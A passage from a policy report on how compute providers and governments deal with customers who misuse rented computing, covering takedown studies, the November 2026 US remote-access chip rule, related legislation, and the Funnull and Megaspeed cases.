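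Two of the datasets came from decoy servers that imitate machines attackers use to magnify their traffic. The third came from customers of the network security company Netscout, and the fourth from totals the services advertise on their own websites. For each dataset, the researchers fitted a statistical model of the usual trend and seasonal changes, then tested whether attacks fell below its predictions. The percentages in the last two columns below are converted from the model's published coefficients.

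| Source of the counts | Weekly attacks before and after the first seizures | Simple fall | Fall according to the model | Model's estimate for Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% | 37% fall |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% | 24% rise, not significant |
| Netscout, attacks of the type these services mostly sell | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% | 18% fall |
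| The services' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% | 9% fall, not significant |

All four falls after the first seizures were statistically significant, but attacks recovered within about six weeks. The second round had no significant effect in any dataset. Netscout's count of other attacks, which depend less on these services, did not fall significantly after either round.

The last column is a reason for caution, because attacks in two of the datasets fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when nobody seized these services, as they did a year later. With only two Christmases in the data, the model could not reliably estimate the usual seasonal change. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures probably contributed, because 2022 was the only year in which all four counts fell significantly. They treat their estimates as an upper limit on the seizures' effect, which seems right.

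#### How the researchers counted displacement

The researchers ran the page that displayed a police notice to visitors of seized domains, so they could record where people went. Visits came from 653,107 addresses, about a quarter of which were used to visit more than one seized site. The researchers also followed the services' announcements of new domains and used estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, to see how many people visited those domains.

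Just over half of the services seized in the first round came back, typically within a day. All 11 seized in the second round returned, typically within two days, but the replacement sites received 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals had. Attack counts showed that the operation was not a lasting success, though the drop in visits alone might have suggested that it was. Two services that accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks survived both rounds, and new small services made up for much of what the others had lost.

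After police seized 15 domains in an earlier operation in December 2018, attacks recovered in about the same time. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one service was back among the million most visited websites within three days, using a domain it had registered beforehand.

A British campaign that targeted customers did better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people that these attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. This is a better comparison than one Christmas with another, because the other countries went through the same months without the advertisements. The effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended.

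Takedowns may still change who uses these services. *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), the researchers' summary of their work, says it would be a success if teenagers and gamers left the market to more committed criminals. For AI, this would be a poor result if the committed users were the ones a government most wanted to stop.

### The disruption of Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment, lost far more of its suppliers. After members harassed a Canadian activist in August 2022, a public campaign pressed technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which had protected it from attacks, withdrew on 3 September. A Russian competitor took over and left two days later. Several of the world's largest carriers later blocked traffic to the forum, and it was offline for about a week in September and again in October.

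Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, compared the forum's daily posts, discussions and active users in the two months before 3 September with those in the four months after. Activity roughly halved and was still at that level when their data ended in December. About 87 percent of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed.

The researchers looked for displacement in three places. Messages in the forum's Telegram channels rose sharply while it was offline, then declined as members returned. As companies suspended the forum's domains, visitors moved between six of them, but almost all returned to the main one when it recovered. Activity at the forum's largest rival did not change significantly. The researchers also used the rival as a comparison, since a general loss of interest in such forums would probably have affected it too. These measurements don't show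 whether the people who left harassed anyone elsewhere.

Kiwi Farms' loss lasted longer than the fall in attacks and at least as long as the fall in spam after McColo. The difference is probably partly because a forum's members value it for the other members, whereas someone buying an attack can use any service that works. An AI developer looking for chips is more like the attack buyer, provided another company has enough chips to rent out.

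The forum's owner also responded by using a hosting company he had founded. So a site that loses one supplier after another may become its own host, although it still needs carriers. An AI developer could try the same, but would need to buy the chips.

### What AI misuse would leave to measure

All these studies depend on someone outside the host recording the abuse, and such records have large gaps even for ordinary abuse. Noroozian and colleagues, who call these gaps blind spots, combined eight sources in their study of Dutch hosts and found that 93 percent of the abusive pairs of domain and address appeared in only one source.

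Some uses of AI would lead to complaints, but the company that rents out the chips would seldom receive them. The table lists where they would most likely go.

| Use of AI | Who would notice | Who would probably receive the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Making sexual deepfakes | The person shown, or someone who knows them | The website showing the images, and its host |
| Writing or speaking to victims of a scam | The victim or the victim's bank | The bank, the police, or the phone or messaging company |
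| Running attacks on computers | The target's security staff | The company whose addresses the attack came from |
| Training or fine-tuning a model | Probably nobody outside | Nobody |

Virtualine received complaints about a forum showing sexual images because it hosted the forum. If a model had made the images on another company's chips, that company would probably have received no complaints. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* says the hosting reseller should deal with abusive content first, then the hosting provider, with a similar order for domain sellers. These companies can follow that order without knowing where the content was made.

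Attacks run by a model are the misuse most likely to be traced to the compute provider, because the target can see an IP address. But that address may belong to an ordinary server that relays the model's instructions. The server's host would then get the complaint, and the compute provider would learn of it only if investigators traced the attack past that server.

Training leaves even less evidence, because most of its traffic stays inside the cluster. No decoy server would record it, and the harm may come months later, when someone runs the model on different chips.

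#### Signals that a compute provider has

A compute provider can learn about large training runs from its own accounts. A run on 30,000 chips for 90 days uses about 65 million chip-hours, while fine-tuning on one eight-chip server for a week uses 1,344. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts. At that power, the large cluster's chips alone would draw 21 megawatts, and the single server's chips would draw less than 6 kilowatts.

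These figures make size a much better signal for AI training than for phishing. A provider could investigate each of its few very large customers without a program that flags thousands of innocent ones. But it can learn little about a customer's purpose from size, because running a popular chatbot can also keep a large cluster busy for months. Size doesn't help at all with the single server, which looks the same whether its customer is adapting a model to answer insurance questions or to write scam messages.

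Having the figures does not mean that anyone will check them for abuse. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how shared hosting providers respond to security warnings, found that most monitor their systems to keep them running well and few look for abuse. A permissive compute provider may likewise prefer not to ask how customers use its chips.

The larger difficulty is that the provider controls most of this evidence. Carriers could record CyberBunker's scans even if it ignored every complaint, but a compute provider that refuses to cooperate can withhold its records of billing and chip-hours. The electricity supplier or the building's owner might still notice a very large cluster, but they would not know who was renting it. There is also no public register of sub-let chips like the one Alrwais and colleagues used for addresses.

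Governments would also find it hard to tell whether enforcement had worked. Vu and colleagues could see attacks return after six weeks because they had attack counts from four independent sources. Nobody keeps a weekly count of unauthorised training runs. If a government shut down a compute provider and its customers moved to another, outsiders might not find out until one of those customers released a finished model.

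## Laws and rules: what compute providers must check

A compute provider that controls the evidence about its customers will share it only if it wants to or has to. The first broad US rule on rented AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

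### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, for years controlled where chips went but treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now covers rented access indirectly, by controlling chips according to who will rent them.

A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to a customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule depends on where the customer or its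 parent is headquartered, so it covers a data centre in Norway that rents that much computing power to a Chinese company. Johnson instead describes the rule as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre abroad bought its chips for another purpose and later starts renting to these customers, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

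#### How much computing counts

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one.

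An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. The new rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer, though someone fine-tuning a model on a single server is far below its threshold. The rule measures how many chips a customer can use at once, regardless of how long the customer uses them.

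#### What a provider has to find out

Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This is a narrow know-your-customer check. A provider must establish which country a customer ultimately belongs to, but need not ask whether the customer is a criminal or plans to train a dangerous model.

A provider gains little legal protection by deliberately not asking about its customers. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. CyberBunker's operators were not convicted of aiding their customers' crimes because they had not known about particular offences in time. That defence would be much weaker under the export rules for an exporter or data centre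 that deliberately avoided learning who owned a large customer.

One exemption does require the provider to know what the chips are for. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because the bureau does not consider them the same threat to national security. A provider normally cannot see which model a customer is running, so it would probably have to rely on the customer's word that a cluster was recommending videos, unless it inspected the customer's work much more closely than cloud companies usually do.

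#### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Renting chips in Virginia to a Chinese company involves none of these, so the rule appears not to cover American cloud companies' domestic data centres. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another law firm's guide, concludes that the bureau has narrowed but not entirely reversed its old position on cloud computing.

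The rule also doesn't cover customers from most countries, whatever they intend to do. A European fraud group could rent a thousand chips in Malaysia without triggering it.

#### How the United States could enforce it

The US government can stop a data centre in Southeast Asia from buying more chips, even though American police cannot raid it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing of chips. It could add individual foreign companies to its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling them controlled goods without a licence.

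This threat should work best on a provider that plans to add or replace chips. The Dutch host whose records Bijmans and colleagues studied responded to outsiders who could damage its business, and few outsiders could damage a cloud company more than the government that decides whether it gets new Nvidia chips. A provider that is content with its current chips or can buy Chinese ones has less to lose.

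The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

### How US law got there

The bureau decided in January 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. Wiley concludes that until November 2026 export controls did not stop a data centre from renting chips to customers in countries where it would have needed a licence to ship the same chips.

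#### The customer identification rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department first proposed a rule to make cloud companies identify their customers. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and keep details such as addresses, payment sources and beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

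The proposal covered ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so it would have applied to much of the trade that bulletproof hosts depend on. It defined a foreign reseller as anyone abroad who opens an account and passes the service on to others. MaxiDed's merchants would have fitted this definition when they rented from American companies. But they posed as ordinary retail customers, and a supplier that did not know they were reselling would have had no reason to ask about their customers.

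The proposal relied on a 2021 executive order for customer identification and on the 2023 order on AI for the reports on model training. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports. The department could still have issued the identification rule under the 2021 order but seems never to have done so.

#### The diffusion rule and its suspension

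In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the export of some models' parameters. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the bureau announced it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure which parts still applied, because some only restated older guidance. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

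When the bureau suspended the diffusion rule, it also issued guidance on AI training. It warned that a company might need a licence if it knew that chips would train a model for a Chinese customer and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider could seldom know what the model would be used for. The November rule is much easier to apply, because a provider can find out where a company has its headquarters.

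In May 2026, the bureau had to clarify that its other rules still applied even though it was not enforcing the diffusion rule. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

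#### Conditions on chips sold to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications for the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips. Approval requires, among other things, that the buyer have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and that the applicant list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

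So for most of 2026, a company in China that bought H200s under this policy had to check who used them remotely, while a Malaysian-owned data centre with better chips had no such duty under export law. The January rule at least established that the bureau could make customer checks a condition of supplying chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a more direct measure, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled goods as it regulates their export, with licences and penalties. The bill would not itself require providers to check their customers.

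Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced their version in December 2025. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives as the reason that the 2018 export control law does not explicitly address remote access. In February 2026 supporters urged the Senate to vote on it, in ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), which calls remote access a loophole that stops the bureau from fully enforcing its controls. (ARI is the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

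The details of the bill will determine which providers it covers. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Compute providers rent out chips under many kinds of contract. If the law didn't cover one kind, a provider could probably switch to it more easily than it could change its business.

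The Senate had apparently not passed the bill by early December 2026, but Congress was close to restricting chip sales through the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee now supported adding the restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts three bills in the package and describes the AI Overwatch Act as its centrepiece. That act would stop sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. If it passes without a provision on remote access, Chinese developers will have more reason to rent the chips they can't buy.

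The Remote Access Security Act would still be useful now that the November rule exists, because it could cover chips that never leave the United States. It would also give the rule a stronger legal basis, since a data centre might argue that renting chips to a new customer does not transfer them to anyone. The bureau issued the rule under the 2018 law without the usual advance notice and public comment, but it will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the details.

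| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it reach renting? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule, proposed January 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Yes, for all foreign customers | Apparently never made final |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Mainly exporters of chips and models | Mostly indirectly, through licences for chips | Never enforced; mostly repealed in November 2026 |
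| H200 licensing policy, January 2026 | Exporters to China and Macau, and their buyers | Yes, as a condition of a licence | In force |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Exporters of chips, and data centres abroad | Yes, above about 760 H100s, for customers from certain countries | In force; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody until the bureau writes rules under it | Yes | Passed by the House; apparently not by the Senate |

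### What the research proposals would add

The American rules are mainly meant to keep computing power from China. Egan and Heim, however, proposed their know-your-customer scheme in 2023 so that the government would know about frontier AI development wherever the developer came from, and would have warning of a sudden advance.

They also argued that governments can control rented computing more precisely than chip sales. An exporter cannot take back a delivered chip if the buyer misuses it, but a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer gets and end the service at any time. On this view, renting chips to a doubtful customer may be safer than selling them, but that advantage is lost if a permissive provider doesn't monitor how the chips are used.

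Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to exempt nearly everyone except frontier developers, and adjusted by the government as chips and training methods improved. The November rule has a much lower threshold but applies it to fewer nationalities. A regulator could combine the two by checking the ownership of every customer above 760 chips but asking only the very largest about their purpose.

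Heim and colleagues later described four roles for compute providers. The November rule gives providers a limited version of three of them.

| Role | What the provider would do | Nearest duty under the November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' models and the computing equipment from theft and attack | None; the rule has another subject |
| Record keeper | Keep information about large customers and their use of computing for the government | Establish who owns and controls the customer |
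| Verifier | Check whether customers' accounts of what they are doing are true | Check the customer's headquarters and, for the exemption, its purpose |
| Enforcer | Limit or end service to customers who break the rules | Get a licence or stop serving the customer above the threshold |

The verifier's role, confirming what customers report about themselves, is the hardest to put into law. A provider can check a company's headquarters against public registers and corporate filings, but it would need the customer's cooperation or an outside auditor to check that the customer has tested a model for dangerous abilities. Bulletproof hosting offers no precedent for this role, because nobody asked hosts to confirm such reports.

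### Rules in Europe and Southeast Asia

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on developers and users of AI systems. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the European Commission. The company that rented out the chips does not have to confirm the figure, so a dishonest developer faces no check from its provider under this law.

Other European rules do apply to cloud companies. The NIS2 directive requires them to secure their own systems and report serious incidents, which is close to the role of securer. The Digital Services Act, which counts cloud computing as a hosting service, requires hosts to give people a way to report illegal content and to inform the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A cloud company that discovered a customer using its machines to plan a poison attack would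 presumably have to report it. But that duty begins only when the company learns of the threat, and none of these rules requires a cloud company to find out who its customers are before renting them chips.

Britain's network security regulations of 2018 likewise require cloud companies to protect their services, not to identify the people who rent them.

Malaysia, now a large data-centre hub, regulates the movement of chips. Since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to export US-made AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through it, and must notify the government 30 days in advance. This could catch a smuggler sending servers to China, but a foreign customer who uses the chips in Malaysia needs no permit because the chips don't cross the border.

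Singapore was reviewing the American rule the day after it was announced, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Singapore may also develop its own approach. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade publication, argues that Singapore's licensing of AI data centres makes the country a template for permits to use computing power. A government that licenses data centres could make customer checks a licence condition and enforce them with its own inspectors, without controlling the chip supply. That would remove the main weakness of the American rule, which depends on the US government finding out what data centres abroad are doing.

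### The bar on telling the government

An American cloud company that finds something worrying when it checks a customer might not be allowed to report it to the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government customers' records or stored content. The government can obtain both through legal process such as a subpoena or warrant. A company may also disclose them with the customer's consent, in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or when it has to protect its own rights and property.

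The exceptions fit ordinary crime better than AI development. If a provider suspects that a foreign developer is using a front company to train a model, it can't point to an emergency or a victim, and the customer is unlikely to consent. The provider can refuse further service, but it may break the law if it volunteers the customer's records to the Commerce Department. The department would struggle to ask a court for those records if it doesn't know about the customer.

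The law lets a provider check customers and keep notes on them, but it can restrict sharing what the provider finds. A company that can't share its findings has less reason to check, and even one that wants to share them may need legal advice first.

Congressmen Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. It would relax the bar by letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). Moolenaar says in the same press release that the bill "will require them to protect their products" by verifying who their users are. The release's summary of the bill mentions no such requirement, so the voluntary version is probably accurate.

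Voluntary reporting would help providers that already want to cooperate, but it would do nothing about permissive providers, which have few suspicions to report because they do not look for suspicious activity. Even mandatory reporting achieved little among American banks until regulators began to impose penalties.

### Objections to customer checks

#### Cost

Checking a very large customer costs little compared with what that customer pays. At $2 an hour for each H100, a common price in 2025, a customer at the November rule's threshold would pay about $1.1 million a month. Even a $10,000 investigation would cost less than 1 percent of the first month's rent.

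Uncertainty about the rule may cost providers more than investigating customers does. A provider has to trace ownership through holding companies in several countries, find out whether a reseller is passing chips on, and decide whether its own sites count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider using separate machines for customers from the listed countries. This could leave chips idle in one group of machines while customers wait for the other. The firm also identifies the threshold and how the bureau adds up computing power as key subjects for industry comments.

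The objection that checks are expensive is much stronger for small customers, as MaxiDed's thin margins suggest. The January 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign customer, including someone renting one cheap server. A threshold exempting small customers would avoid the expense of checking them but leave small-scale misuse unchecked.

#### Privacy

Customers may have honest reasons to keep their identity or their work secret. A start-up may not want competitors to learn how much compute it has rented, and a dissident group may fear its own government. Customer records can also leak, as Media Land's did, and a register of everyone training large models would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services.

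Supporters of checks, such as Heim and colleagues, reply that a provider can do most of what they propose without reading anyone's data. A customer renting 760 chips is nearly always an organisation, and companies already disclose their owners to banks. This is a good answer for large customers, but it would be weak if governments lowered the threshold to reach individuals with a single server or asked providers to establish what a model was for, since either would require much more intrusive checks.

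#### Lost foreign business

Customers who dislike being checked may go to a provider that does not check. If only American companies had to check customers, foreign competitors would gain that business and the United States would no longer be able to monitor those customers. Such arguments carry political weight. The diffusion rule was suspended amid protests from industry and allied countries, and never took effect.

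The November rule partly answers the objection, because it ties the duty to the chips. A Malaysian provider and the overseas branch of an American one face the same requirement if both use Nvidia's best products. A customer can avoid the rule only by using other chips, staying under the threshold or hiding its ownership. American companies may even gain business, since their data centres at home appear to be exempt and they don't need the licences that other companies need in the five additional countries.

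This answer will hold as long as customers prefer American chips. China has its own chip makers, and EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that its Commerce Ministry threatened on 17 November 2026 to retaliate over the rule if the United States acted alone. If China does retaliate, an international provider might be punished by one government for obeying the other.

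#### Front companies

Customer checks may also miss the customers who matter most. Stark Industries' business passed to a supposed recruitment firm within days of the EU's sanctions, and a developer with far more money could presumably set up a more convincing company. The rule's requirement for information about indirect control is meant to address this, but a provider has to rely on the documents it can obtain because it cannot search an office or question a director under oath.

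Even a check that a determined customer can pass is useful. It forces the customer to create false documents, which are evidence of intent if investigators later find them. It also takes away the provider's excuse, because a data centre that rents a thousand chips to a company with no staff, no product and no visible income would find it hard to argue that it didn't know of a problem.

### When not checking is lawful

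Bulletproof hosts refused specific demands from police, courts or victims, but before November 2026 a data centre abroad that rented chips to a Chinese company generally faced no comparable demand. Nobody had ordered it to check the customer, and the bureau treated the service as outside export law in its opinions. Those who wanted to change this called it a loophole, conceding that the renting was legal.

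This limits what a provider's earlier behaviour can show. A provider that rented thousands of chips to a Chinese developer in 2025 without asking many questions was permissive by the standard of Egan and Heim's proposal, but it was not refusing checks that the law required. It might have become careful as soon as a law required it, or it might have looked for a way around that law.

Some earlier deals may still have been illegal. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad, so a data centre that pretended to own chips that a Chinese company controlled could have broken the older rule. The bureau may also judge earlier deals more strictly than most lawyers do. The November rule makes several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served these customers remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable".

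Much of the compute rental that could worry a government is still lawful. For customers from countries that are not under embargo, no American rule in force appears to require a general check on who is training a model or why. A cloud company that doesn't ask is making a business decision. It is less like MaxiDed than like the reputable hosting companies that rented servers to MaxiDed's merchants, which followed the rules that applied to them and seldom checked anything more.

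From 17 February 2027, a data centre abroad that keeps renting more than the threshold to a company from a listed country, without a licence or an exemption, will be defying a legal requirement. What it loses as a result will be direct evidence of what happens to compute providers that refuse to comply.

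## How compute providers have treated their customers so far

Until that deadline passes, the best guide to how compute providers will treat a duty to check customers is how they have acted without one. No court has ruled on a provider's conduct in any of the cases below. The evidence comes from official allegations, outside researchers' measurements, press reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources, and the companies' own statements. The best-documented case involves two of the largest cloud companies but concerns ordinary servers, not AI chips.

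### Funnull on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Funnull is a content delivery network that served hundreds of thousands of fake investment sites. The US Treasury sanctioned the company and its Chinese administrator on 29 May 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the Treasury alleges that Funnull was linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI, and that the schemes it directly supported cost American victims more than $200 million.

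In October 2024 the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull was sending traffic through servers at Amazon and Microsoft. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that when Silent Push looked again in January 2025, dozens of the same addresses were still forwarding visitors to Funnull's sites. Funnull benefited from the providers' size, because a company that blocks Amazon's addresses also loses access to thousands of legitimate sites, while it would lose almost nothing by blocking a small Russian host.

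Amazon replied that it already knew about these addresses and had suspended every account it could link to them. It said the account holders had obtained the servers by fraud and never paid for them, so Amazon was losing money and had every reason to stop them. It also complained that Silent Push had not used its abuse-reporting form. Microsoft said it enforces its use policy when it detects violations.

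By May, Silent Push no longer saw any Microsoft addresses in Funnull's network, but it still saw Amazon addresses, including one that seemed to date from 2023. Amazon said it had stopped hundreds of attempts by the group that year.

The address from 2023 had been in Funnull's network for at least 16 months by May 2025, which does not fit well with Amazon's description of servers that fraudsters held briefly and never paid for. Perhaps somebody was paying, or Funnull was using an honest customer's hacked account. There may also have been no server left, because a domain name can keep pointing to an address after the customer using that address has gone. The January finding is stronger evidence against Amazon, because those addresses were still forwarding traffic three months after Silent Push had published them.

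#### Why closing accounts did not work

Amazon claimed to have caught Funnull more than 1,200 times, according to Zach Edwards of Silent Push. Edwards was surprised that Amazon had not noticed that all the addresses involved led to the same network.

Amazon seems to have treated each account as a separate offender. Edwards thinks that Funnull used "account mules", people who open accounts for someone else. Closing such an account barely hinders the real customer, who can get another one. Richard Hummel of Netscout described the same problem with the pro-Russian group NoName057(16), which can do its damage even if it keeps a server for only an hour.

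To end the relationship, Amazon would have had to look for the customer behind the accounts. Silent Push found the connection from outside by tracing domain names to IP addresses. Amazon could have done the same, and it had payment and login records that no outsider could see. Edwards wants cloud companies to take back every IP address from a reseller that has rented addresses to many criminal sites, and to refuse to serve that reseller again.

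Amazon was at first a deceived provider, and its case shows that good intentions may not be enough to keep a bad customer out. It had the money, skill and financial motive to exclude Funnull, but still failed to do so for months after Silent Push had publicly named the customer. Microsoft's result suggests that Amazon could have done better, though Funnull may have left Microsoft for its own reasons.

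A developer could use a false account in the same way for a small AI job. Fine-tuning a model for a week on an eight-chip server costs about $2,700 at $2 per chip-hour, and the customer could finish before the first bill is due. A provider is much less likely to rent thousands of chips to a new account without a contract and a large advance payment.

### Megaspeed and its supplier

The most serious official allegations against a company that rents out AI chips concern Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If they are right, Megaspeed's offence was closer to smuggling than to failing to check its customers. The case is still useful because it shows how Nvidia dealt with a doubtful customer.

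Most of the dates in the table come from Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), which summarises statements by both governments. The others come from AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) and The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
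|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs start investigating Megaspeed and other companies over server purchases |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed in person; Nvidia puts it on a "no sell" list |
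| February 2026 | Singapore's police find too little evidence to charge Megaspeed's former chief executive |
| 16 November 2026 | The US government publicly confirms a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List |

#### What a check on Megaspeed would have found

Megaspeed's revenue grew from nothing in 2023 to $294 million in 2024, and its assets grew from $33 million to $3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Yet its accounts show that it spent less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, so either it had not yet paid for most of those assets or somebody else had financed them.

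The people behind the company were also hard to trace. Megaspeed belongs to another Singapore company, formed only in October 2023. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, could not locate the Singaporean behind the business. They visited the address of a different company he owned and found a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of that company.

Official lists of directors would not have been enough to establish who controlled Megaspeed. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, reportedly stepped down as managing director in late 2023, but Megaspeed says she did not leave the company until August 2025. Singapore's police investigated her as one of the people who controlled it and concluded that she had knowingly played down her role under questioning. They gave her a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

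A check on ownership and funding is supposed to find these facts. They don't prove that Megaspeed diverted any chips, and some honest AI cloud companies have also grown from almost nothing in a year. According to press reports, Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client.

#### What Nvidia and the US government did

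Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the government's request for records, apparently without a court order. McColo's carriers had acted in much the same way, but McColo went offline at once, while Megaspeed kept the chips it already had. The US government has not disclosed how much of the $4.8 billion Megaspeed had spent by June 2025, but Megaspeed's accounts suggest that it held a lot of hardware by the end of 2024.

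Nvidia's executives were more reassuring in public. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the company, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as claiming that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Warren cites two interviews, one of them from November 2025, five months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its list. The listing and Huang's claim do not strictly contradict each other, because a company may stop selling to a customer as a precaution.

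Warren also complained that Nvidia still listed the server maker Supermicro as a partner. In March 2026 US prosecutors had charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send $510 million of servers to China. The charges she describes are against individuals, which gives Nvidia some reason to treat Supermicro differently from Megaspeed, but Supermicro is also a far more important partner. The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied was similarly slow to drop resellers that brought it business.

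The Commerce Department took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Because this was a judgement about risk, the department did not have to prove that Megaspeed had broken the law.

Politics probably explains much of the delay. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because it did not want to worsen relations with China. A provider's chance of losing its chip supply therefore depends partly on diplomacy, whatever the evidence against it.

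Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count could show whether chips are missing, but not who has been using the remaining ones over a network. Megaspeed is also paying the firm, so the review is not equivalent to a government inspection.

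#### Singapore's use of fraud law

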